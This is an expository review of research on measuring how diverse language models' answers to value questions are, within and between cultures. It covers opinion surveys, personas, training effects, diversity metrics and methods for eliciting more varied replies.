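# Eliciting culturally varied value judgements from language models, and measuring their diversity

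## Value questions, opinion surveys and the narrowness of model answers

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn patterns from very large amounts of text and write replies to what users type. Many of the questions users ask have a factual answer, but others are value questions, where the answer depends on what a person considers good, right or important. People disagree about these, within countries as well as between them. A model asked the same value question many times tends to give nearly the same answer each time. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get a wider range of answers from models and to check whether that range resembles the human one.

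The World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, asks people how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 55 countries, where the average country scored about 4.8 and countries typically fell about 1.5 points above or below that. People within each country also disagree. Models' answers vary much less. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) put eighteen items about what the world is like, such as whether it is safe or dangerous, to eight current models ten times each. Each model's answers differed little between runs, and the eight models together covered a narrower range than the 5,171 adults used for comparison.

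Diversity is how much a set of answers to the same question differs, so a diversity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which answers it covers. Within-culture diversity is the spread among the people, or simulated people, of one country or group. Between-culture diversity is the difference between the answers given for different countries or groups. A model that gave every simulated Nigerian the Nigerian average answer, and every simulated Swede the Swedish average, would get between-culture diversity right but show no within-culture diversity. Cultural alignment is how close a model's answers are to those of a particular human population.

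### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and what it has written so far. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. When a survey question asks for a single number, the answer depends almost entirely on one draw. If a model gives 92% probability to the answer 7 on the divorce question, 6% to the answer 6 and 2% to the answer 5, about 92 of every 100 runs will produce a 7.

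Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 2 the example becomes 71%, 18% and 11%; at T = 0.5 the answer 7 takes more than 99%; and at T = 0, by convention, the software always picks the most probable token. The order of the options never changes, so a higher temperature cannot turn a minority answer into the leading one. An answer with almost no probability stays rare until T is so high that longer replies become nonsense. Many systems also apply a cut-off called top-p, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up, for example, 90% of the total. At T = 1 that would leave only the 7 in the example.

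Fifty runs of a model are fifty draws from one distribution, so they are more like asking one respondent fifty times than asking fifty respondents once. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people give the same answer to identically worded pairs of personality items about 73% of the time. Gemma did so 99% of the time and Qwen only 54%, and seven models were above the human average. High agreement between runs is therefore common but not universal. It is hardly a defect in itself, since users generally want consistency, meaning compatible answers when nothing relevant has changed.

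To get something like a population, researchers vary the prompt. The usual device is a persona, a description of the person the model is to answer as. One persona from Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, describes a 68-year-old Australian man, Roman Catholic, respectful of authority and open to strangers. The description becomes part of the text on which the model bases its probabilities, so each persona can produce a different distribution. Whether it does is another matter. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the one-line persona "You are a philosopher" moved none of their four scales of beliefs about the world, though it did shift some answers on a longer survey about human nature, knowledge and morality. (They and others also use "persona" for the character that a model acquires in training, such as the helpful assistant. The narrower sense is the useful one for survey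 work.)

### What training does to the range of answers

To build a chatbot, developers first pretrain a model on raw text. This yields a base model, which continues any text the way similar texts usually continue. Supervised instruction tuning then trains it on examples of good replies. In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two replies, and the chatbot is trained to make the preferred kind more probable. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement among people as noise. If 60% of raters prefer one reply about divorce and 40% prefer another, a model that always gives the first will score better than one that gives it 60% of the time.

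Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, looked for this effect in five pairs of small open models. In each pair, one model had gone through preference training, or one more round of it, and the other had not. They simulated populations of respondents and asked which colour goes with a word such as "chalk", and which of two animals or politicians is more like a third. Each simulated person answered the colour question twice, so they could tell whether the members of a population differed from one another or all wavered in the same way. On the measure of difference between members, people scored 15.82 and every model scored well below that. The preference-trained models were mostly as narrow as their partners or narrower, except for the Gemma pair when the temperature changed. In the similarity task, a few models without preference training reached the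 human level.

In these results, adding unrelated or scrambled Wikipedia sentences before the question widened the spread of answers more than personas did, so a wider spread doesn't necessarily mean that a model is imitating different people. The models were also small, even for 2024, and the questions were about colours and concepts rather than values.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested models on open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. They sampled 50 replies per request from each model at temperature 1.0 and scored how similar each pair was, with scores near 1 meaning nearly the same content. The average similarity between a model's replies to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto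 word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found much the same similarity figure but dispute its meaning, because any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic, a rough length and a tone. Even pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither team has human answers to the same requests, so we don't know how much of this convergence is specific to models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. They also found that rewording a request, for instance by asking for the imagery of a startling poet, cut the share of the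 most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify, so the model can evidently still produce a good part of the missing variety.

Diversity is easier to judge on value questions, because surveys supply human answers for comparison. Ziaei tested the base model Llama 3.1 70B and the successive training stages of Tulu 3, which was built from it. The model at each stage received personas based on real survey respondents in twelve countries and answered six questions, for 10,000 answers in all. The diversity score is the standard deviation of the simulated answers within each country divided by that of the real ones, so a score of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's do within a culture. The base model scored 1.22, which means its answers varied more than people's. Supervised instruction tuning lowered the score to 0.59, and preference training raised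 it slightly, to 0.64. Other finished models scored between 0.58 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed to give a usable answer about one time in six).

This conflicts with the usual account, in which preference training causes the narrowing. Most of the models that Murthy and colleagues used for comparison had already gone through instruction tuning, so their study could detect only a loss that came afterwards. Ziaei found that most of the loss came before that point. That evidence is limited, because it covers a single model family and the base model, which has no chat format, received its questions in a different layout. It is safer to conclude that the training that turns a base model into a chatbot narrows its answers, but how much each stage contributes is unsettled. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) likewise finds that instruction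 tuning reduces the match with human distributions, although pretrained models, which match better, are bad at following instructions. Training on survey answers narrowed Ziaei's models further, though it might be expected to reverse the loss.

### Surveys as the human yardstick

The World Values Survey has run since 1981 in waves several years apart. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the survey's samples as large and representative, covering 120 countries and territories with more than 90% of the world's population. Besides the ten-point moral items, the survey's questions include whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be good, bad, or something the respondent would not mind.

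That item is one of ten used in the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map condenses the answers into two axes. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular values, which go with more acceptance of divorce, abortion and euthanasia. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as environmental protection and tolerance of foreigners. Each country is a single point, so the map makes distances between countries easy to read but doesn't show disagreement within them.

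Models can also be placed on the map. In 2026 The Economist gave the survey to 25 frontier models, in an investigation quoted in *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True. Most landed on the self-expression side, though some distance apart.

An older scheme comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, who based it on questionnaires that IBM employees filled in around 1970. It scores each country on several dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism, power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal) and uncertainty avoidance. Later versions have six dimensions. These scores also describe countries, not individuals, and were originally based on the staff of one company.

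Researchers use countries as a rough stand-in for cultures, largely because the data are organised by country. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that countries contain very different populations, while languages and religions cross borders. They also show how a national figure can hide errors about the groups within a country. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A, a model that swaps the two percentages still gets the national figure of 50% exactly right. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) accordingly compares models with individual Europeans by social background as well as by nationality.

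Adding personal details to the prompt does not automatically solve the problem. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) gave two models the demographic profiles of 685 real respondents in each of 30 countries and asked 42 questions from the European Social Survey. Within a country, the models' answers were almost unrelated to those of the people whose profiles they were given. The study was large enough to detect even a very weak relation, so a small sample does not explain this result.

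### Differences between countries

Models can understate the differences between countries as well as those among people within a country. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on 19 moral survey items. They compared the probabilities that a model assigns to opposed statements, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never", rather than sampling answers. They averaged the result over five pairs of words and two phrasings. On a scale from −1 to 1, the variance between countries averaged 0.075 in the survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the five models. For a second survey, by the Pew Research Center, which covered 39 countries and eight topics, the figures were 0.138 for people and 0.006 to 0.032 for models. For divorce alone, they were about 0.125 and 0.004 to 0.024. Homosexuality is among the topics that divide countries most, but two models'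 scores placed it among those on which countries agree.

The size of that gap deserves some suspicion, because survey averages and differences in log probability have no common unit, so the ratio between their variances depends partly on scaling. Counting "don't know" as zero on a scale that starts at one may also have inflated the human figure, because it makes countries with many such answers look stricter than they are. The correlations, which do not depend on units, show that the topics on which a model's answers varied most between countries were not the ones on which real countries differ most (from −0.20 to −0.04 across the models, none statistically significant), although 19 topics is a small sample. A more serious limitation is that the models were tiny and mostly old, GPT-2 among them, with at most 774 million parameters. Most of them had no preference training, so preference training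 cannot explain why their answers varied so little between countries.

Tao and colleagues ran an early test of the obvious remedy, naming the country in the prompt. They asked five GPT models, the latest of them GPT-4o, the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. Without a country in the prompt, GPT-4o's answers placed it closest to Finland and furthest from Jordan. They then told each model to answer as an average human being born and living in a given country, for 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o's average distance from a country's real position on the map fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and for the models from GPT-4 onwards the match improved for 71% to 81% of countries. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland, which it had nearly matched by default, rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

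Large models can evidently produce between-culture differences on request, but with errors that are hard to predict. The experiment prompted them for an average person and produced one point per country, so it does not measure diversity within cultures. Newer work such as *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), which includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares a model's answers with a country's whole distribution. Another approach is to ask directly for a country's average score, as *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (2024) did for 18 moral items in 63 countries. This tests a model's information about a population, which may differ from the answers it would give as a member of that population.

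### Three aims of pluralistic alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values, and pluralistic alignment attempts this when people's values differ. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims of pluralistic alignment. Wu and Bodhwani apply all three to the same question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

Overton pluralism means showing the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the set of ideas that the public regards as acceptable at a given time. Asked about car-free streets, a model would set out the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions and for keeping access as it is. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and including too wide a range falsely presents fringe views as equal to the rest.

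Steerable pluralism means that a model answers faithfully from a perspective the prompt specifies. For example, a model told to put people with limited mobility first should reason from that priority throughout. A prompt can also steer the model by naming a country or supplying a persona. Steering typically fails when the model stereotypes, giving every member of a group the view that outsiders associate with that group.

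Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a specified population does. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, repeated runs should return those answers at those rates. The aim requires someone to specify the population, and a model that achieves it will also produce harmful opinions as often as that population does.

A model can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. A model that gave the same balanced survey of all three positions on every run would satisfy the Overton aim with no diversity between runs. Agreement between runs is a failure only under the distributional aim, and only if the population disagrees. A persona that always gives its country's most common answer may be well steered and still misrepresent the country. Each aim therefore needs its own evidence, and researchers have gathered more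 for some aims than for others. Of the 29 papers that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria, 18 tested distributional pluralism, 16 tested steerable pluralism and four tested Overton pluralism, with some papers counted under more than one heading. None of the four Overton tests divided its population by country or social group.

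## How the spread of answers is measured

Researchers score diversity in several ways, and the choice of score can change which of two models looks more like people. In an invented example, a survey question has four options, from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). Of the people asked, 40% choose option 1, 30% option 2, 20% option 3 and 10% option 4. Four models answer the question 20 times each. The first always picks option 1. The second guesses at random and happens to pick each option five times. The third reverses the human split, picking options 1 to 4 two, four, six and eight times. The fourth matches the human split exactly, picking them eight, six, four and two times.

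| Model | Distinct answers | Normalised entropy | KL divergence from people | Earth mover's distance from people | Average distance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always option 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Even guessing | 4 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Human split reversed | 4 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| Human split | 4 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

The two distance columns measure how far a model's answers are from people's answers in the survey, and lower values are better. The other three columns describe only the model's answers.

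### Counts and entropy

The simplest score is the number of options that appear at least once. It separates the model that always picks option 1 from the rest but cannot distinguish the other three, because an option that turns up once in 20 runs counts as much as one that turns up ten times. The count can still detect severe narrowness. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) applied it to questions from the World Values Survey. Before any cultural training, six open models used more than two options, but far fewer than the human figure of 3.61.

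Entropy also accounts for how often each answer occurs. If p is the share of runs that gave a particular option, entropy is −Σ p ln p, where Σ sums over the options. It is 0 when all the answers agree and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K options are equally frequent. Dividing by ln K gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. For the human split, entropy is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28, and dividing by ln 4, or 1.39, gives 0.92.

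The reversed model also scores 0.92, although it gives the least popular human answer four times as often as people do. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which option has which share. Guessing at random scores higher than people do, so more entropy is not always better. Zhang and colleagues warn that a higher diversity score does not by itself mean a more realistic model.

The result also depends on which answers count as the same. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses statements about controversial social norms with four options, two agreeing and two disagreeing, each for a different reason. It reports one entropy over all four options and another over agreement and disagreement only. A model that always agreed but alternated between the two reasons for agreeing would score 0.5 on the first measure and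 0 on the second.

### Distance from the human answers

KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence compares two distributions option by option. If m is the model's share for an option and h the human share, the divergence is Σ m ln(m/h). It is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as the model puts more weight on answers that people rarely give. For the model that always picks option 1, the sum has a single term, ln(1/0.4) = 0.92.

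A model that guesses evenly among the options scores 0.12, much closer to people than the model that always gives the most popular answer. It does so well only because people are fairly evenly divided. If 97% of people chose option 1 and 1% chose each of the others, guessing evenly would score 2.08 and always picking option 1 would score 0.03. An average over many questions therefore depends on how contested the questions are, and interpreting it requires the score for guessing evenly on the same questions.

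KL divergence also depends on its direction. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) and *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) both compute it from people to the model, as Σ h ln(h/m), where h and m are the human and model shares for each answer. This direction penalises a model for leaving out answers that people give, and *Measuring the Machine* uses it to find minority answers that models underweight. A model that always picks option 1 scores infinity, because it gives no weight to three options that people choose. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism* averages these scores over many questions, so a single infinite score would make the average infinite.

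A common remedy is to add one imaginary answer to every option before calculating the shares. This makes the score finite, but the score then depends on the number of runs. A model whose behaviour stays the same scores 0.68 after 20 runs and 1.92 after 200. Jensen-Shannon divergence needs no added answers because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) calculates it with base-2 logarithms, so it runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, a model that always picks option 1 scores 0.40, one with the reversed split scores 0.15, and one that guesses evenly scores 0.04. The base also affects KL divergence, where a score of 0.92 with natural logarithms becomes 1.32 with base 2.

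None of these scores uses the order of the options. If people answer 1, a model that answers 2 scores as badly as one that answers 4. The earth mover's distance, or Wasserstein-1 distance, does take order into account. It treats the shares as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps. On a single scale, this equals the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares. People's cumulative shares are 40%, 70% and 90% after the first three options, while the model that always picks option 1 is at 100% from the start, so its distance is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0. The reversed model has the same distance, although its KL divergence is half as large.

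Guessing evenly across the options again comes closer, with a distance of 0.5. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) divides the distance by its largest possible value and subtracts the result from 1, which gives this blind guessing an alignment score of 0.83. Real models with too much spread can likewise score better than those with too little. In Ziaei's comparison, the base model's answers varied more than people's, yet it had the smallest earth mover's distance of all (0.52, against 0.59 for GPT-4o).

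If a model gives only one answer, which answer scores best also depends on the measure. The modal answer, here option 1, gives the best KL divergence and the best plain accuracy score. The median answer, option 2, gives the best earth mover's distance and would lower it from 1.0 to 0.8.

### Distance between respondents

Another measure compares the answers with one another. The distance between two answers is the number of steps between them divided by the largest possible number (three in the example), and the score is the average distance over all pairs of runs. Twenty runs make 190 pairs. The human split scores 0.38, and guessing evenly among the options scores 0.44. The reversed split also scores 0.38, because the formula doesn't use human data.

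Unlike entropy, this score rises when answers lie further apart. Ten answers of 1 and ten of 2 have a normalised entropy of 0.5 and an average distance of 0.18. Ten answers of 1 and ten of 4 have the same entropy but an average distance of 0.53, the highest possible with 20 runs. The score is therefore highest when answers are split evenly between the two extremes, rather than spread over the whole scale.

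Human references for such scores are comparable only if the calculations agree. Zhang and colleagues pair individual people from different countries and report a human reference of 37.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, report 44.07, but they represent each country by its majority answers. They also treat a respondent's answers to 223 questions as the coordinates of one point and measure the straight-line distance between points. Their reference contains no disagreement within countries at all. (They add a "structural" version that uses fewer pairs, and a check on how much of the models' diversity is random noise.)

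### Free text

Open-ended replies have no numbered options, so researchers have to decide which replies count as the same answer. In *MemBubble* (2026), a language model groups replies that serve the same purpose. The study counts the groups and also calculates the entropy over them, because the count alone does not show whether nearly all the replies fall into one group. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses a smaller classifier to form the groups and divides the number of groups by the number of replies. When four models reasoned in English, this score was between 26% and 38%, or about four to six different answers in 15 replies. The score tends to fall as replies are added, because later replies often repeat earlier ones. In the multiple-choice example, it could not exceed 20%, because there were 20 replies and only four options.

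Diversity can instead be measured by comparing meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The diversity score in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) is the average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of replies, where eᵢ and eⱼ are the vectors of the two replies. Xu and Zhang instead report the average similarity, which was 0.81 to 0.88 for the same four models in English.

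Schaeffer and colleagues found that these similarity scores are high even for replies with different ideas. The scores may be especially misleading for value questions. Two replies that take opposite sides on divorce share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they can score as similar, while two replies that express the same view in different words can score as less similar. Classifying replies by the position they take comes closer to what the survey question measures, but the classifier's errors then affect the score.

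The Vendi score combines the two approaches. It uses the similarity between every pair of replies to calculate an effective number of distinct replies. If any two replies were always either identical or completely different, the score would equal e raised to the power of the entropy, which is 3.6 for the human split, 4 for even guessing and 1 for the model that always picks option 1. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) calculates the score separately for correct and incorrect responses to reasoning problems, because a model's mistakes can also be diverse.

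### Within cultures and between them

When answers come from several countries, a single score can obscure how much they vary within each country and how much they vary between countries. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, can be split into these two parts. Suppose people in country A answer 1 or 5 equally often, and people in country B answer 5 or 9 equally often. All the answers together have a mean of 5 and a variance of 8. Each answer is 2 points from its own country's mean (3 for A and 7 for B), so the within-culture variance is 4. Each country's mean is 2 points from the overall mean, so the between-culture variance is also 4. The two parts add up to the total variance of 8.

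A model that answers 3 for every person in A and 7 for every person in B keeps all of the between-culture variance and none of the within-culture variance. Another model might answer 1 a quarter of the time, 5 half of the time and 9 a quarter of the time, whichever country the prompt names. Its total variance is 8, the same as the human total, but none of it is between cultures.

Comparing only people from different countries doesn't fully solve this. In the example, two such people are 4 points apart on average. The model that answers 3 and 7 also scores 4, even though its answers don't vary within either country, and the model that ignores the country still scores 3. The pairwise score of Zhang and colleagues has this limitation, so a high score doesn't show that a model distinguishes cultures.

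*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) measures variation between countries separately from variation within them, using answers to 40 World Values Survey items converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Between-country variation is the standard deviation of the country means, and within-country variation is the standard deviation of answers from people in one country. From 1981 to 2022, between-country variation grew for 27 of the 40 items, and it rose by 141% for the justifiability of homosexuality. The human reference for between-culture diversity therefore depends on which survey wave is used.

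The share of variance that lies between countries also depends on the topic. Palikot, Haas and Kryś, in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, found no area of life where it exceeded the one half in the invented example. Country accounted for about 31% of the variance on sexuality and 9% on science and technology, so most human disagreement on these questions is between people of the same country.

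Ziaei's ratio of standard deviations measures the spread within a culture. On some questions, the spread both within and between cultures can disappear completely. Asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, a version of Tulu 3 trained on survey answers gave 1, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 simulated respondents in eleven countries, and GPT-4o also showed no spread. The most common human answer was also 1, but the average was 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria, and answers varied widely in both countries.

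*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) measures the between-culture part of the spread by comparing the standard deviation of societies' averages in models and in a human survey. Four models reached 47% to 54% of the human figure, after correction for sampling noise in the survey. Without this correction, the human figure would exaggerate the real differences between societies, because averages from limited samples differ partly by chance.

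Many studies report a correlation between simulated and real country averages. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), the correlation for Claude across the 27 EU member states was between 0.63 and 0.70, depending on the outcome. A correlation shows whether countries with higher real averages also have higher simulated ones, but not whether the differences between countries are the right size. If a model shrank every difference to a tenth of its real size, the correlation would still be 1.

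### How many runs are enough

The scores in the table are for 20 runs that match each model's probabilities exactly, but real runs seldom do. A model whose probabilities equal the human split has a 12% chance of never giving option 4 in 20 runs. Small samples also bias the scores. The same model would average a normalised entropy of about 0.87 instead of 0.92, and a KL divergence of about 0.08 instead of 0. A survey of a thousand people has almost no such bias, so comparing it with 20 runs makes a model's answers look slightly less varied and less accurate than they are.

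Using fewer runs limits the possible scores. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) notes that entropy over N runs cannot exceed ln N. Five runs on a ten-point question therefore have a normalised entropy of at most 0.70, even if every answer is different. Wang and colleagues calculate entropy from three responses per question. On agreement, the three responses either all match or split two to one, so entropy divided by ln 2 can only be 0 or 0.92. Averages over many questions are still informative, but a score for a single question gives little information.

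*People Are Not Just Their Countries* reports the results of asking ten commercial models questions from the European Social Survey 20 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 76.9% of the questions, and DeepSeek V4 did so on 15.1%. Even when all 20 answers are identical, other answers could still have a combined probability of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

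Researchers can estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* applies to repeated model answers. They repeatedly draw random samples from the recorded answers, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score for each sample. The variation among these scores indicates how far the original score might be off. The samples cannot include a rare answer that never appeared in the original runs.

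### Option order, wording and forced choice

More runs do not help if the answers depend on the layout of the question. A model that always picks the first option has a KL divergence of 0.92 when the most popular human option leads the list, and 2.30 when the list is reversed. Pooling both versions would give a normalised entropy of 0.5, which could be mistaken for disagreement about values, though it comes only from the order of the options.

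Shen and colleagues tested how strongly such details affect the results. They asked open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, 206 questions from the World Values Survey in English. They measured each model's distribution of answers in three ways: from the probability of the option's label (such as "A") as the next token, from the probability of the full answer ("A. Strongly agree"), and from ten sampled replies at temperature 1.0. They combined each method with three prompt layouts: a plain question, one that supplied the opening words of the reply, and one with a solved example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the order of the labels or replaced the letters with digits.

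None of these changes affects the meaning of a question, so a stable method should give the same result each time. Shen and colleagues counted how often the leading answer changed and used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure shifts in the whole distribution. All three methods were unstable, though less so with larger models. The method that uses the probability of the full answer was the most stable on average. Averaging over the prompt layouts did not remove the effect of labels and their order. The models whose leading answer changed most with the layout also tended to be most affected by the labels, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.93 depending on the method.

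Models can treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and reading the probability of one instead of the other could change the leading answer on more than half of the questions. In most models without instruction tuning, the leading answer changed more often than in their tuned versions, but the distribution shifted less. The untuned models' options were nearly tied, so a small shift was enough to change the leader. An unstable leading answer can therefore be a sign that probability is spread widely across the options.

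A method can also be stable but useless, for example if it gives every option the same probability whatever the question. Shen and colleagues therefore checked whether the answers respond to relevant information. Naming one of six countries in the prompt brought the distributions closer to that country's in almost every case, but the sampled replies of several models barely changed. They also had GPT-4-turbo write everyday scenarios, such as a spouse suggesting that elderly parents move in, and asked the models to rate two possible actions. The correlation between these ratings and the models' survey answers was mostly 0.1 to 0.3. Even a well-measured spread of survey answers may therefore be a poor guide to the advice a model gives. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and reading token probabilities is often impossible with closed models, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

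Other studies confirm that prompt wording and answer format affect the answers. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), eight versions of the prompt led to inconsistent answers on 56.3% of 249 survey questions, but most of the changes were small. On 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared plain replies with replies in JSON, a machine-readable format that many applications require, and found that JSON made answers more alike. That study asked models to name something in a category rather than to judge it. For survey questions, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* reports that the answer format can determine whether a ranking of countries is correct or reversed.

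Models sometimes refuse to answer forced-choice questions, which also makes spread harder to measure. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, refusals ranged from 0.8% of replies for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison kept only the questions that all ten models answered, which excluded eight, most of them on controversial topics or particular institutions. Disagreement on controversial topics is much of what a diversity score should capture. Shen and colleagues instead divide each unusable reply equally among the options. This leaves the leading answer unchanged but makes the model's answers look more varied than they were. In the four-option example, a model that chose option 1 ten times and refused ten times would get a normalised entropy of 0.77, even though all its answers were the same.

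## Asking for several different answers in one prompt

When a model gives an answer little probability, running the same prompt more times rarely produces it. An alternative is to ask for several answers in one prompt, so that the model has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on everyday chatbot requests and used it to build the Community Alignment dataset. The study began with a survey that compared the replies people prefer with the replies models write.

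### People's preferences and models' replies

The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample was nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. The 60 prompts were ordinary requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or one for productivity tips. Each person saw 20 of them in their own language (Indians could choose Hindi or English) and picked a favourite from four replies to each.

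Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four replies to each prompt. One was its default reply. The researchers instructed it to vary the other three along a value dimension, with one at each pole and one balanced between them, and selected those three by hand. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. For the rest, it concerned individualism or gender roles.

On each axis of the map, choosing the traditional or survival reply counts as 0, the balanced reply as 0.5 and the secular or self-expression reply as 1. A person's position is the average of their choices. To place 21 models on the same map, the researchers sampled 20 replies per prompt from each model, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced reply each one fell on. GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time on replies with known labels. In English, nearly all the models landed in the secular, self-expression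 quarter of the map, while people landed in all four quarters. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both axes.

That figure favours the models in one way, since the lowest scores on the two axes can come from different models. But it may also exaggerate the gap, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which a person chose the default reply. People did so 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. If the prompts divide evenly between the axes, an American's position on each axis rests on about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the three remaining replies would typically land about 0.25 from the middle of the scale, so some of the human spread is probably noise. With the default replies included, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial share in every country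 still fell on the survival side.

The distributions looked much alike in all five countries, so the survey found diversity within cultures but little between them, at least on these axes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were so mundane. A request for travel tips, unlike the map's original questions, gives people little to disagree about along national lines.

### Why independent replies teach a model so little

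Developers usually collect preferences by sampling a few replies independently and asking people to choose among them. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One annotator would like a reply that draws on their faith, and another would like a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, both have to choose by length or tone, and the data doesn't show that the annotators wanted different things. Hiring more annotators doesn't help, because training can reinforce only the differences between chosen and rejected replies, and none of these replies is religious.

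This is close to what happened with the survey prompts. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four independent replies included at least one traditional reply, and 30% included at least one survival reply. If the rate were the same for every prompt, 15% of sets would correspond to about 4% of individual replies being traditional. Raising the temperature didn't reliably widen the range of values. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues likewise found that replies to open-ended requests stayed similar at high temperatures, and they attribute part of the problem to the templates that mark the turns of a chat.

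A more favourable reading of this sameness is that four similar replies may each contain a good range of views. According to Lake, Choi and Durrett, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, training removes irrelevant and unhelpful material and produces longer replies that combine what a base model would have spread over several. Such replies could be better for a reader, but they don't help with collecting preferences, because a choice among four balanced replies still can't show which view a person favours.

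### Writing the replies together

To get more varied answers, the Community Alignment study instructs the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and to separate them with a specified marker. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. With the instruction, the share of sets containing a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival reply from 30% to 53%, although the instruction names neither value.

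For one prompt, "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o's four independent replies all opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one welcomed the chat as a needed break, another proposed talking through the task, a third suggested starting with five minutes of work, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. These replies differ in attitude, though the differences don't fit neatly on either axis of the map.

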